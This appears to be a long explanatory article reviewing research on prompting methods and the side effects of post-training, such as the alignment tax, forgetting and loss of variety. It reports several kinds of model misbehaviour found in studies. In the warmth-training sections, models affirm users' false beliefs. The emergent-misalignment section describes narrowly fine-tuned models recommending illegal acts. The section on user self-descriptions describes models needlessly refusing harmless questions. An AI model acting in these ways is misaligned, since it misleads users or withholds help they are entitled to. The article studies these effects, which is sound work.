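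Another model had learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding 1 to each digit, and adding 2 to each digit. Nothing in the input showed which task to do, so it got each one right about a quarter of the time. Adding a prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90 and 98 per cent. With a prefix, a deeper model could also combine two of these tasks, sorting the digits and then adding 1, with 93 per cent accuracy. But a prefix achieved only 1 per cent accuracy on a task that needed a new skill, counting how often each digit occurred. Training the same number of weights inside a similar model gave 92 per cent on that task, so the prefix didn't fail because it had too few adjustable values.

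The results fit the idea of elicitation, but the theory is less conclusive for real assistants than for these toy models. The fixed-ratio rule applies to one layer with unchanged input. Once a prefix changes the first layer's output, the second layer receives different input and can divide its attention differently. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably in practice, and that longer prefixes changed them more, although the models still performed poorly. Petrov and colleagues accept that later layers can divide their attention differently, and leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

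*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes another kind of limit. The researchers pretrained a model to predict the flips of coins with every possible bias. As this model sees more flips, its best guess settles around a single bias. Suppose it has to predict flips from a coin that lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time. The ideal predictor would consider only those two possibilities, but no sequence of flips in the prompt can make the pretrained model do this. Soft prompts improved its predictions but didn't remove the limit, and changing the weights was more flexible.

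A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 written prompts of ten tokens. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They also prove that a prompt much shorter than its task usually can't correct a model that fails without it, and that a prompt much longer than its task can outweigh the question, so that different questions get the same answer. A prompt that works on a set of examples will reliably work on new ones only if the set is large compared with the prompt's length.

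These theorems cover arbitrary tasks, including those that training has not prepared a model for. In ordinary use, a short prompt such as "Translate this into French" works well because the model can already translate.

### GEPA

Nobody can try every prompt, so developers use programs that search for a good one. One such program, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), has a language model read a record of what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. It works on systems that call a model several times with a different prompt for each job, such as writing search queries or writing the answer.

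The developer provides a simple starting prompt for each job, a set of example tasks and a program that scores the results. GEPA uses some of the examples for finding faults and the rest for comparing candidates. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an existing candidate, which is a complete set of prompts for the system.
2. It runs the candidate on a few examples and records the model's reasoning, its searches, the scores and any comments from the scoring program, such as an error message.
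3. A language model reads this record together with one of the prompts, works out what caused the failures, and writes a new version of that prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same few examples. If the score has improved, it keeps the new candidate and tests it on the whole comparison set.

When it has used up its allowance of runs, it returns the candidate with the highest average score.

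Suppose the search prompt produces the query "Halvard Quennell birthplace", which finds nothing. The scoring program reports that the answer was on a page about the craftsmen of Whitby, whereas a reward of 0 would have shown only that the attempt had failed. The rewritten prompt might include the instruction "If a search for a person fails, search for people in the same trade", which could also help with questions about other obscure craftsmen.

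GEPA keeps any candidate that does best on at least one example, unless another candidate matches or beats it on every example. When choosing which candidate to revise, it more often picks those that do best on many examples. Always revising the candidate with the best average could leave the search stuck on one approach. In a comparison on four tests, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best candidate.

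Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with the average of its group. They ran both on six tests, starting from Qwen3 8B. HotpotQA and HoVer require the system to find and combine information from several documents, IFBench tests whether it follows precise instructions, and PUPA tests whether it can get help from an outside model without revealing private details. The other two test mathematics.

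| Test | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than reinforcement learning on average, and used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per test compared with 24,000. The widely quoted figure of 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs.

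Nearly all of the advantage comes from the two document-search tests. On the other four, the average difference is less than 1 point, and reinforcement learning won clearly on AIME. This makes sense because a few sentences can explain how to write a better search query, while skill at competition mathematics is harder to explain so briefly. For example, GEPA's prompt for HotpotQA advises looking for a broader subject that the first document mentions but doesn't cover.

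The reinforcement learning run was also small compared with the last stage of Olmo 3's training, and its 24,000 attempts raised the HotpotQA score by only one point, which makes it a weak baseline. The results therefore show that rewriting a prompt can beat a short training run, especially when the task depends on advice that can be put into words, but not that it could replace the training behind a leading model.

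GEPA also works on models whose weights are secret. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini on the same six tests from 53.0 to 65.2. The prompts it had written for the smaller Qwen model, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0, so most of their content was useful advice about the tasks rather than tricks that suited one model.

But automatic rewriting can make a system worse. A variant of GEPA that merges successful candidates lowered Qwen's IFBench score from 36.9 to 28.2, and an older program, MIPROv2, lowered Qwen's AIME score from 27.3 to 20.0. All these methods need example tasks and a reliable way to score them, which someone with a single question about Quennell doesn't have.

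### Expert personas

People who write prompts by hand often begin by giving the model a persona, such as "You are an expert physicist". Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested personas of three lengths on six models. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 per cent with the shortest personas and 66.3 per cent with the longest.

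The personas did improve some written answers. On MT-Bench, where a language model marks replies out of 10, they raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science questions by 0.60, mostly through better structure and a more suitable tone. Scores for coding fell by 0.65. In one example, a model without a persona correctly calculated a 35 in 36 chance that two dice total at least 3. With a mathematician persona, it wrongly counted nine outcomes by adding 3 and 6.

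Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with behaviour learned in post-training and interfere with knowledge from pretraining. The MMLU results support the claim about knowledge, but the MT-Bench results fit the conclusion less well. MT-Bench scores rose by 0.40 for reasoning and fell by 0.10 for mathematics, although both depend on logic. The benchmark also has only ten questions per category, so small differences may be due to chance. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that a persona shifts a model towards following instructions at the expense of recall.

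The effect was different in two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's solutions. Every persona improved their reasoning, coding and science answers, whether or not its claimed expertise matched the subject, apparently because any long introduction led the models to reason at greater length.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, wrote 1,140 open-ended questions across 38 professions, from cardiologist to software architect, and had GPT-4o mini answer each one with and without an expert role. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table compares the scores with no role, with a general instruction to be an expert, and with a detailed role that another model picked to suit the question.

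| Quality | No role | General expert | Detailed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |

The roles made answers longer and more technical but not more accurate. They helped slightly when people wanted advice, for example about chest pain, and did some harm when people wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation. However, the accuracy score is another model's judgment. If that model favors professional language, it could miss the same errors as a human rater who does.

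Researchers at the Wharton School have tested several popular prompting tips in a series called the Prompting Science Reports. The fourth, *Playing Pretend* (2025), gave six models hard multiple-choice questions and found that expert personas generally made no reliable difference to accuracy. Personas with little knowledge, such as a young child, often lowered accuracy. A persona is therefore a reasonable way to ask for a style, but the studies here give no good reason to expect it to improve factual accuracy.

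### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, has a better basis. A model that must give a number immediately has to do the whole calculation before writing its first token. If it writes out the intermediate results first, it can use each one in the next step. This is why the model could get Quennell's age right after counting the birthdays.

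Telling a model to reason step by step has become less useful because developers now train models to do so without being asked. In the second Wharton report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked each model the same difficult science questions 25 times. For models without built-in reasoning, asking for steps usually raised the average score a little, but it also caused occasional errors on questions they had answered correctly without the instruction. For models with built-in reasoning, it made little or no difference to accuracy, and replies took 20 to 80 per cent longer.

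Those models date from early 2025. The leading assistants of 2026 reason at length by default, and many let the user choose how much effort they use, so adding "think step by step" to a prompt probably helps even less. The reasoning itself still matters, since in Calderon and colleagues' study, written reasoning more than halved the share of stored facts that the strongest models failed to recall.

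### Small changes in wording

An instruction that works on average may still fail because of an irrelevant detail. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the spacing, capital letters and punctuation in prompts that contained examples. Llama 2 13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning.

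Newer models are less sensitive to a stray colon, but a search can still find prompts that sharply lower their accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal so that it looked for a prompt that described the task correctly but lowered the score. The ordinary prompt told GPT-5 Mini to give its answer in the format "### <final answer>". The harmful version kept this instruction and added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76 to 10 per cent.

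The model could still do the mathematics, but it ended most replies with the placeholder itself instead of a number. Neither the trivia nor the strict format seems to have been enough on its own to cause this. Few users would write such a prompt by accident, so the result is weak evidence about typical accuracy, but it shows that a model can fail badly on a prompt that looks harmless to a person.

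### When users describe themselves

People also add details about themselves, which shouldn't affect the answer to a factual question. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a short self-description before questions from five test sets. Some descriptions fitted the question, such as that of a trainee in the relevant science, and others came from a random collection.

Claude Sonnet 3 correctly answered 40 per cent of the biomedical questions in PubMedQA with no description, 48 per cent with a fitting one and 18 per cent with a random one. The later Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 53, 55 and 44 per cent in the same three conditions. On TriviaQA, a random description lowered Claude Sonnet 3's accuracy from 88 to 60 per cent but hardly affected Claude Sonnet 3.5's.

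The researchers examined 2,000 cases in which a random description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something, often when it had answered correctly without the description. One model refused to tell a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli (it is Greece's) because it wouldn't help with illegal activities. Others told users that a question had nothing to do with their job, and a few answered as if they were the person described. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from needless refusals rather than false statements.

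Some descriptions of the user also lowered the newer model's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 3.5 correctly answered 32 per cent of the hard questions in SimpleQA with no description, 16 per cent when the user was described as demanding proof of everything, and 15 per cent when the user was described as believing anything. A model might reasonably adjust its tone to a user's attitude to evidence, but the correct answers are the same for every user.

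All these figures come from tests with a system prompt that told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. Without it, the effects were usually larger. On SimpleQA, a random description changed Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy by 22 per cent of its original value without the system prompt and by 0.3 per cent with it. For Claude Sonnet 3, the change was 89 per cent without it and 58 per cent with it. So a general instruction can remove most of the problem in one model but still leave much of it in another. The study's models are now old, and the improvement from one Claude version to the next suggests that current ones do better. However, assistants that remember past conversations also have far more of this kind of detail in their prompts.

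### Conversations with many turns

Most tests put everything the model needs into one message, whereas people often explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as programming and summarising into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. Across six tasks and 15 models, performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when the models received the full instruction at once.

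The models did almost as well when they received all the pieces of a prompt together as a list, so splitting up the wording did little harm in itself. When the pieces came over several messages, the models' best attempts were only somewhat worse. They mainly became less reliable, with the gap between good and bad attempts roughly doubling. They tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then build on it even after later messages had shown it to be wrong.

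A model's earlier replies are part of the prompt for its next one, so a wrong guess can affect later answers. Suppose a model has said that Quennell came from Hull and written two paragraphs about the port. If the user then hints that Quennell came from a smaller town, the model's own account of Hull may outweigh the hint. Starting a new conversation with all the requirements in one message often works better than continuing to correct the old one.

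### Long and conflicting system prompts

Companies that build products on a language model rely on the system prompt to set rules. Petrov and colleagues note that the model receives the system prompt, the user's message and its own reply as a single sequence of tokens. Nothing in the model's basic design gives the system prompt priority. Models learn to prioritize it during post-training, and how consistently they follow it varies.

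Hu and colleagues found that a system prompt describing a safety monitor helped a model refuse more attempts to bypass its safeguards, raising the refusal rate on one test from 53 to 71 per cent. Models with more training in following system prompts gained more from such instructions, but they also lost more accuracy on MMLU when given an expert persona.

A model is also less likely to follow every rule when the list is long. If it follows each rule 99 per cent of the time, and its failures are independent, it will follow all of 10 rules in 90 per cent of replies and all of 50 in 61 per cent. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model of the time included 68 per cent of them. Models tended to follow instructions near the beginning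 of the list more often than later ones.

The kind of instruction also matters. Olmo 3.1 did very well on IFEval, whose instructions resemble those in its training. On IFBench, which uses less familiar instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini scored only 47.8, and the best prompt GEPA found without merging raised this to 52.7. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a high score on common instructions doesn't guarantee a high score on unusual ones.

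Rules can also conflict with each other or with the user's request. Suppose a system prompt contains the rules "Answer only from the supplied documents" and "Always give the user a direct answer". The documents don't mention Quennell, and the user asks for a best guess. The model can't obey both rules, and small differences in wording may decide whether it declines or answers "Hull". The developer can prevent this by stating which rule takes priority and what to say when the documents contain no answer. For a rule that must never be broken, such as a ban on sending out private data, a separate program that checks each reply is safer than another sentence in the prompt.

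## What else changes when a behaviour is trained in, and does it last?

Deleting a system prompt restores a model's earlier behaviour, but training changes the weights, which the model uses for every task. A change meant for one kind of answer can therefore affect others. Kaplan and colleagues found that training a model on facts about invented places made it forget which countries real places belong to. Skills and manners can also interfere with each other.

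Training examples also usually fit more than one rule. Suppose a developer tries to make an assistant friendlier by training it on a thousand warm replies to users who all happen to be right. "Be friendly" and "be friendly and agree" both fit these examples. The two rules differ only when a user is wrong, for instance about where Halvard Quennell came from, and none of the examples covers that case. Which rule the model follows depends largely on what it learned earlier.

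Any retraining can disturb a model, so researchers need a control to show that a particular behaviour caused a side effect. The best control is a copy of the model given the same amount of training on similar data that doesn't contain the behaviour.

### The alignment tax

RLHF made GPT-3 better at what OpenAI's customers wanted and worse at some standard tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss of ability an alignment tax. The table gives scores out of 100 for the versions with 175 billion weights, which were prompted with worked examples. SQuAD v2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage.

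| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The SFT model is a rough control, because it was also trained further on people's answers. It lost much less than the RLHF model on three of the four tests.

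The last column shows the remedy OpenAI adopted. Each update both raised the reward and improved the model's predictions of random passages from GPT-3's pretraining text. OpenAI used eight such passages for every attempt in reinforcement learning, which roughly doubled the training time. Raters liked the model's answers about as much as before.

Adding pretraining text to RLHF recovered only part of the lost performance. When the prompt contained no worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the RLHF model 13.1, and the RLHF model with pretraining text 15.2. SFT alone also lowered the score, to 15.8, so most of the loss was not specific to reinforcement learning. Some of it may come from how the models worded their answers, since DROP compares the words of an answer with a reference.

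Adding pretraining text during RLHF can also undo gains in truthfulness. In the smallest model, with 1.3 billion weights, RLHF alone raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 31 to 55 per cent, but adding pretraining text lowered it to 30. The largest model kept most of its gain, with its share falling only from about 76 to 71 per cent.

The developers also tried a simpler remedy on the smallest model, strengthening the penalty for drifting away from GPT-3. Even at a hundred times its usual strength, the penalty did not restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. The penalty probably did little to protect performance on reading tests because it applied only to answers to customers' prompts.

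### Training for warmth

InstructGPT's loss of skills showed up on standard tests, but such tests mostly miss the loss that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then used SFT to train five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion weights to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. In the four open models, they kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added ones.

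The researchers compared each model before and after two passes through the data. They used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical examination questions), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. Error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent before training. Afterwards, they were on average 8.6 percentage points higher on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The overall average increase was about 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests.

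The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief. It shrank to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Warm models were also about 40 per cent more likely to affirm a user's mistake, so warmth training can produce sycophancy without any human ratings.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations in a cold style, direct and unemotional, and trained three of the models on them. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of the conditions. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but allowing for length reduced the average gap in error rates only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

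These results rule out retraining itself as the cause of the harm, but they leave some doubt about which part of the warm style was responsible. The warm style included language that validates the user, so the examples may have taught the models a habit close to agreeing with the user. The cold version of GPT-4o also needed a lower learning rate than the warm one, so the two training runs differed in more than style.

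Scores on MMLU and GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who ran only these tests would have noticed little.

Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect, although it lowered one model's accuracy by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as "I can see why you thought of Leeds, but this page says Whitby," or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Nobody knows yet whether either approach preserves both.

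### Loss of variety

A chat assistant asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time. Researchers call this mode collapse, because the model keeps giving its most probable answer, or mode. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of it to raters' preference for familiar text.

One study tested whether people prefer more predictable answers, using a public dataset in which raters had scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and used two large base models to measure how predictable each answer was. For every standard deviation of difference in predictability, the odds that raters found the more predictable answer more helpful rose by 42 to 47 per cent. Correctness can't explain this preference, because the paired answers had equal ratings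 for it. But clear, well-organised writing may be both more predictable and more helpful, so some of the preference may be deserved.

The mathematics of RLHF shows how such a preference reduces variety. Suppose the reward has two parts:

reward = quality + α × log(old probability)

Here α measures the liking for familiar text. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for RLHF, where a larger β means stronger optimisation, gives

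new probability = (old probability)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × quality), rescaled

Suppose a model knows four equally good jokes and tells them 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. With an exponent of 2, the shares become about 53, 30, 13 and 3 per cent. With an exponent of 4, they become about 72, 23, 5 and 0.3 per cent. The model now nearly always tells one of the first two jokes, though they are no better than the others.

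The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers estimated α at about 0.6 from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Their estimate therefore can't be used directly in the formula, and it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Comparing training stages provides another control. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, between 40 and 79 per cent of TruthfulQA questions produced answers that all meant the same thing. This is harmless if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, the user loses a possible sign of the model's doubt.

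Preference training isn't the only cause. The same paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also traces a loss of randomness to instruction training. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers vary more than the target data, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low. So the choice of training examples matters as well as the training method.

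A different prompt can recover much of the lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking for five answers with their probabilities. People rated pairs of jokes from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar. The average was 1.83 when the model wrote one joke per request, 2.93 when it wrote a list, and 3.01 when it added probabilities, so most of the improvement came from asking for a list. For poems, the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities mattered more. The method uses more computation per request, and it can lower quality in smaller models. GPT-4.1 Mini's quality score on poems fell from 61.1 to 56.5.

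### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Some side effects have no obvious connection with the training examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports one such effect, called emergent misalignment. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise this research as showing that fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure computer code can lead a model to recommend illegal acts or express disturbing views on other subjects.

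One possible explanation for the broad misbehaviour is that a model can learn to reproduce faulty programs in more than one way. It can learn a few programming errors, or it can become more likely to give harmful answers in general. Both changes reduce the penalty on the training examples, but only the second affects a conversation about family life. The right control for the effect of fine-tuning itself is a copy trained on the same amount of sound code. The models in the warmth experiments are a less direct comparison. They were also fine-tuned but still refused harmful requests at about the usual rate, so fine-tuning alone does not necessarily cause broad misbehaviour.

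Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect also varied between test questions, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict some of this variation. The training shifted that activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the test questions, as one would expect if both rely on shared weights.

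They then varied the learning schedule, looking for a version that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. This doesn't prove that none exists, but it suggests that adjusting the schedule is not an easy fix. Developers can inspect the data for harmful patterns before training. They also need to test the model on subjects unrelated to the data, because a coding test alone would not reveal changes in its advice.

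### Whether trained behaviour lasts

Later training can undo what earlier training achieved. In the largest Olmo 3 Think model, the extended reinforcement learning at the end erased the whole gain in chat quality from preference training. Later training can also repair damage. Misra and colleagues taught a model false sums, and reinforcement learning then removed them.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, argues that a model disturbed by further training tends to lose what it learned in post-training and return towards its pretrained behaviour. The researchers call this elasticity.

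Their explanation treats a language model as a tool for compressing text. A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes 1 bit to store, and one it gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. The better a model has learned a set of texts, the more compactly it can store them. According to their theory, disturbing the model changes how well it compresses each set of texts, in inverse proportion to the set's size. If pretraining used 5 trillion tokens and post-training used 5 billion, compression of the post-training data would change about a thousand times as much as compression of the pretraining data.

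In some of the experiments, the researchers first trained models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. The positive style faded quickly at first, then more slowly as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. The slowdown is the important evidence, because training on negative reviews would make any model write fewer positive ones. Elasticity was stronger in larger models and in those pretrained on more data.

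The theory relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the researchers did not test it across all of pretraining and post-training. It also implies that a larger post-training set should make behaviour more durable. Developers have greatly expanded post-training since 2024, so the early results may overstate how easily the leading assistants would revert.

Elasticity is compatible with the alignment tax, the loss of pretrained skills during RLHF. Elasticity concerns which earlier training suffers most when another round follows. A model can lose some reading ability during RLHF and then, when its developers train it again, lose its RLHF behaviour faster than its pretrained skills.

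### Staying close to the starting model

How much a model forgets may also depend on how far each round of training moves it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) relate forgetting to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model before and after training. They argue that a model forgets less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning because reinforcement learning tends to find a solution near the starting model.

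Suppose a model solves an algebra problem with a familiar method 30 per cent of the time, with an unusual method 0.01 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. If SFT uses only example answers that follow the unusual method, a model that learns them perfectly will always use that method. Its divergence from the original model is then log(1/0.0001), or about 9.2. Reinforcement learning that rewards every right answer equally multiplies the probability of both methods by the same factor. Once all its attempts succeed, the model uses the familiar method almost every time, and its divergence is only about 1.2, so it has changed much less than the SFT model while solving the problem just as reliably.

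InstructGPT's results fit this account only in part. On SQuAD with worked examples, the smallest model scored 58.9 before post-training, 46.6 after SFT and 48.1 after RLHF, so RLHF did slightly less damage. In the largest model, RLHF did far more damage than SFT, as the table above shows. The comparison is imperfect because the SFT models made 16 passes through the example answers, while reinforcement learning started from models that had made only two, with some pretraining text mixed in. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always causes less forgetting.

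More recent evidence supports keeping the model close to its original version during training, since the self-distillation tested by Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting of old facts. But a stronger penalty for moving away from the original did not protect InstructGPT's reading scores, so staying close on one kind of prompt does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities on another. Adding data from earlier training helps with this because it trains the model directly on other kinds of text.

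Neither remedy removes the need to test the model again after each update. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest InstructGPT for twice as long, still including pretraining text, its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The tests must also resemble real use. OpenAI's release tests for its sycophantic GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy. The warm models' errors increased most when the user also stated a false belief or expressed sadness. A useful test would therefore include several versions of the question about Quennell's birthplace, with one from a sad user who is sure the answer is Leeds.

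## How does later training compare with pretraining?

Pretraining uses far more text than any later stage. A well-known fact may appear thousands of times in the pretraining text and only once, if at all, among the example answers for SFT. Much of what a model knows depends on this repetition. Style, values and the willingness to answer depend on it less, so later training has more influence over them.

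### How often a fact appears

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000. The count is rough, because a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked contained the full answer and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

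People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This is the opposite of the models' pattern, and it suggests that questions about obscure subjects are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing those documents considerably reduced accuracy on questions that had originally had many. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that had had few, because the model did badly on them either way. Questions about Halvard Quennell, who has two web pages, would be in this second group.

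Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly as models got larger. If the trend continued, a model would need 10^18 weights to match human accuracy, or 10^15 according to the paper's introduction. Neither figure is a realistic forecast, since the largest model used to establish the trend had 176 billion weights. Putting a relevant passage in the prompt removed the models' disadvantage on rare facts.

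### Why the wording has to vary

Repeating a fact in the same words during pretraining isn't enough to ensure that a model can answer questions about it after fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. A model trained on one biography per person, repeated hundreds of times, could continue the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. A model trained on five biographies per person, with different wordings and sentence orders, answered 96.6 per cent correctly.

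When a model had been trained on a single biography of each person, a simple classifier that used the model's internal activity at a person's name could predict the employer only about 2 per cent of the time. The model had linked the employer to the sentences that came before it, so it didn't recall the employer when a question contained only the name. When the model had been trained on the varied biographies, the classifier was right almost every time.

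Fine-tuning didn't repair the problem, even in a larger model after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Adding questions and answers about half of the people to the pretraining text raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6 per cent, with only one biography per person. This supports using question-and-answer pairs in mid-training. Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one, so the many texts about Isaac Newton may help a model recall a fact about Quennell. However, these models learned only from biographies, and real web text is much less orderly.

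### How many facts fit into a model

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured in bits how much factual knowledge models store. Storing a birthplace drawn from 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6, bits, and storing all the details of one invented person takes 47.6 bits. Models with up to half a billion weights stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. With 1,000 appearances, the model's design made little difference.

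These figures allow an estimate for a model with 7 billion weights. It assumes that the ratio holds at that size, that every fact appears 1,000 times in varied wordings, that the training text contains nothing else, and that names take up no space:

7 billion weights × 2 bits / 47.6 bits per person ≈ 294 million people

Each person has six independent details, including gender, so the model could hold about 1.8 billion facts. If each fact appeared only 100 times, it could cover only half as many people, 147 million. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a further factor of 20, which would leave about 7 million people. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start, much as a trusted website's name would, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

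By this arithmetic, storing Quennell's birthplace takes about four weights, so lack of capacity doesn't explain why a model gets it wrong. How often a fact appears in the training text limits what a model learns much more than capacity does. At roughly 70 tokens per biography, showing a model the biographies of 294 million people 1,000 times each would take about 20 trillion tokens, more than three times Olmo 3's pretraining text.

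Larger models still recall more facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, on facts such as the founding years of institutions and the specialisms of little-known researchers. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91 per cent of the variation. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Scores on reasoning tests, however, have risen quickly for models of a given size. Better training seems to improve a model's skills without increasing the number of facts it can recall at a given size.

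The choice of questions may exaggerate the effect of model size, because Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. Cautious models can also score tens of percentage points too low because they refuse questions they could answer correctly.

### Labelling the pretraining text

Researchers have also tried to steer models away from unwanted text during pretraining, which developers usually leave until later. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to rate every sentence for offensiveness, then put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence, and the researchers prompted it with the "good" marker to generate text. The average offensiveness score of that text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.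 They applied the same method to personal information and to computer code that breaks a style guide.

To test whether timing mattered, the researchers gave other models ordinary pretraining first and added the markers only for the last half or last tenth of the text. Starting earlier worked better. The scores for personal information, where lower is better, were 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the last half and 0.0023 in the last tenth. This isn't a comparison with RLHF, because the late-starting models also learned from labelled text. The researchers tried reinforcement learning too, but left it out because it did worse than the supervised methods.

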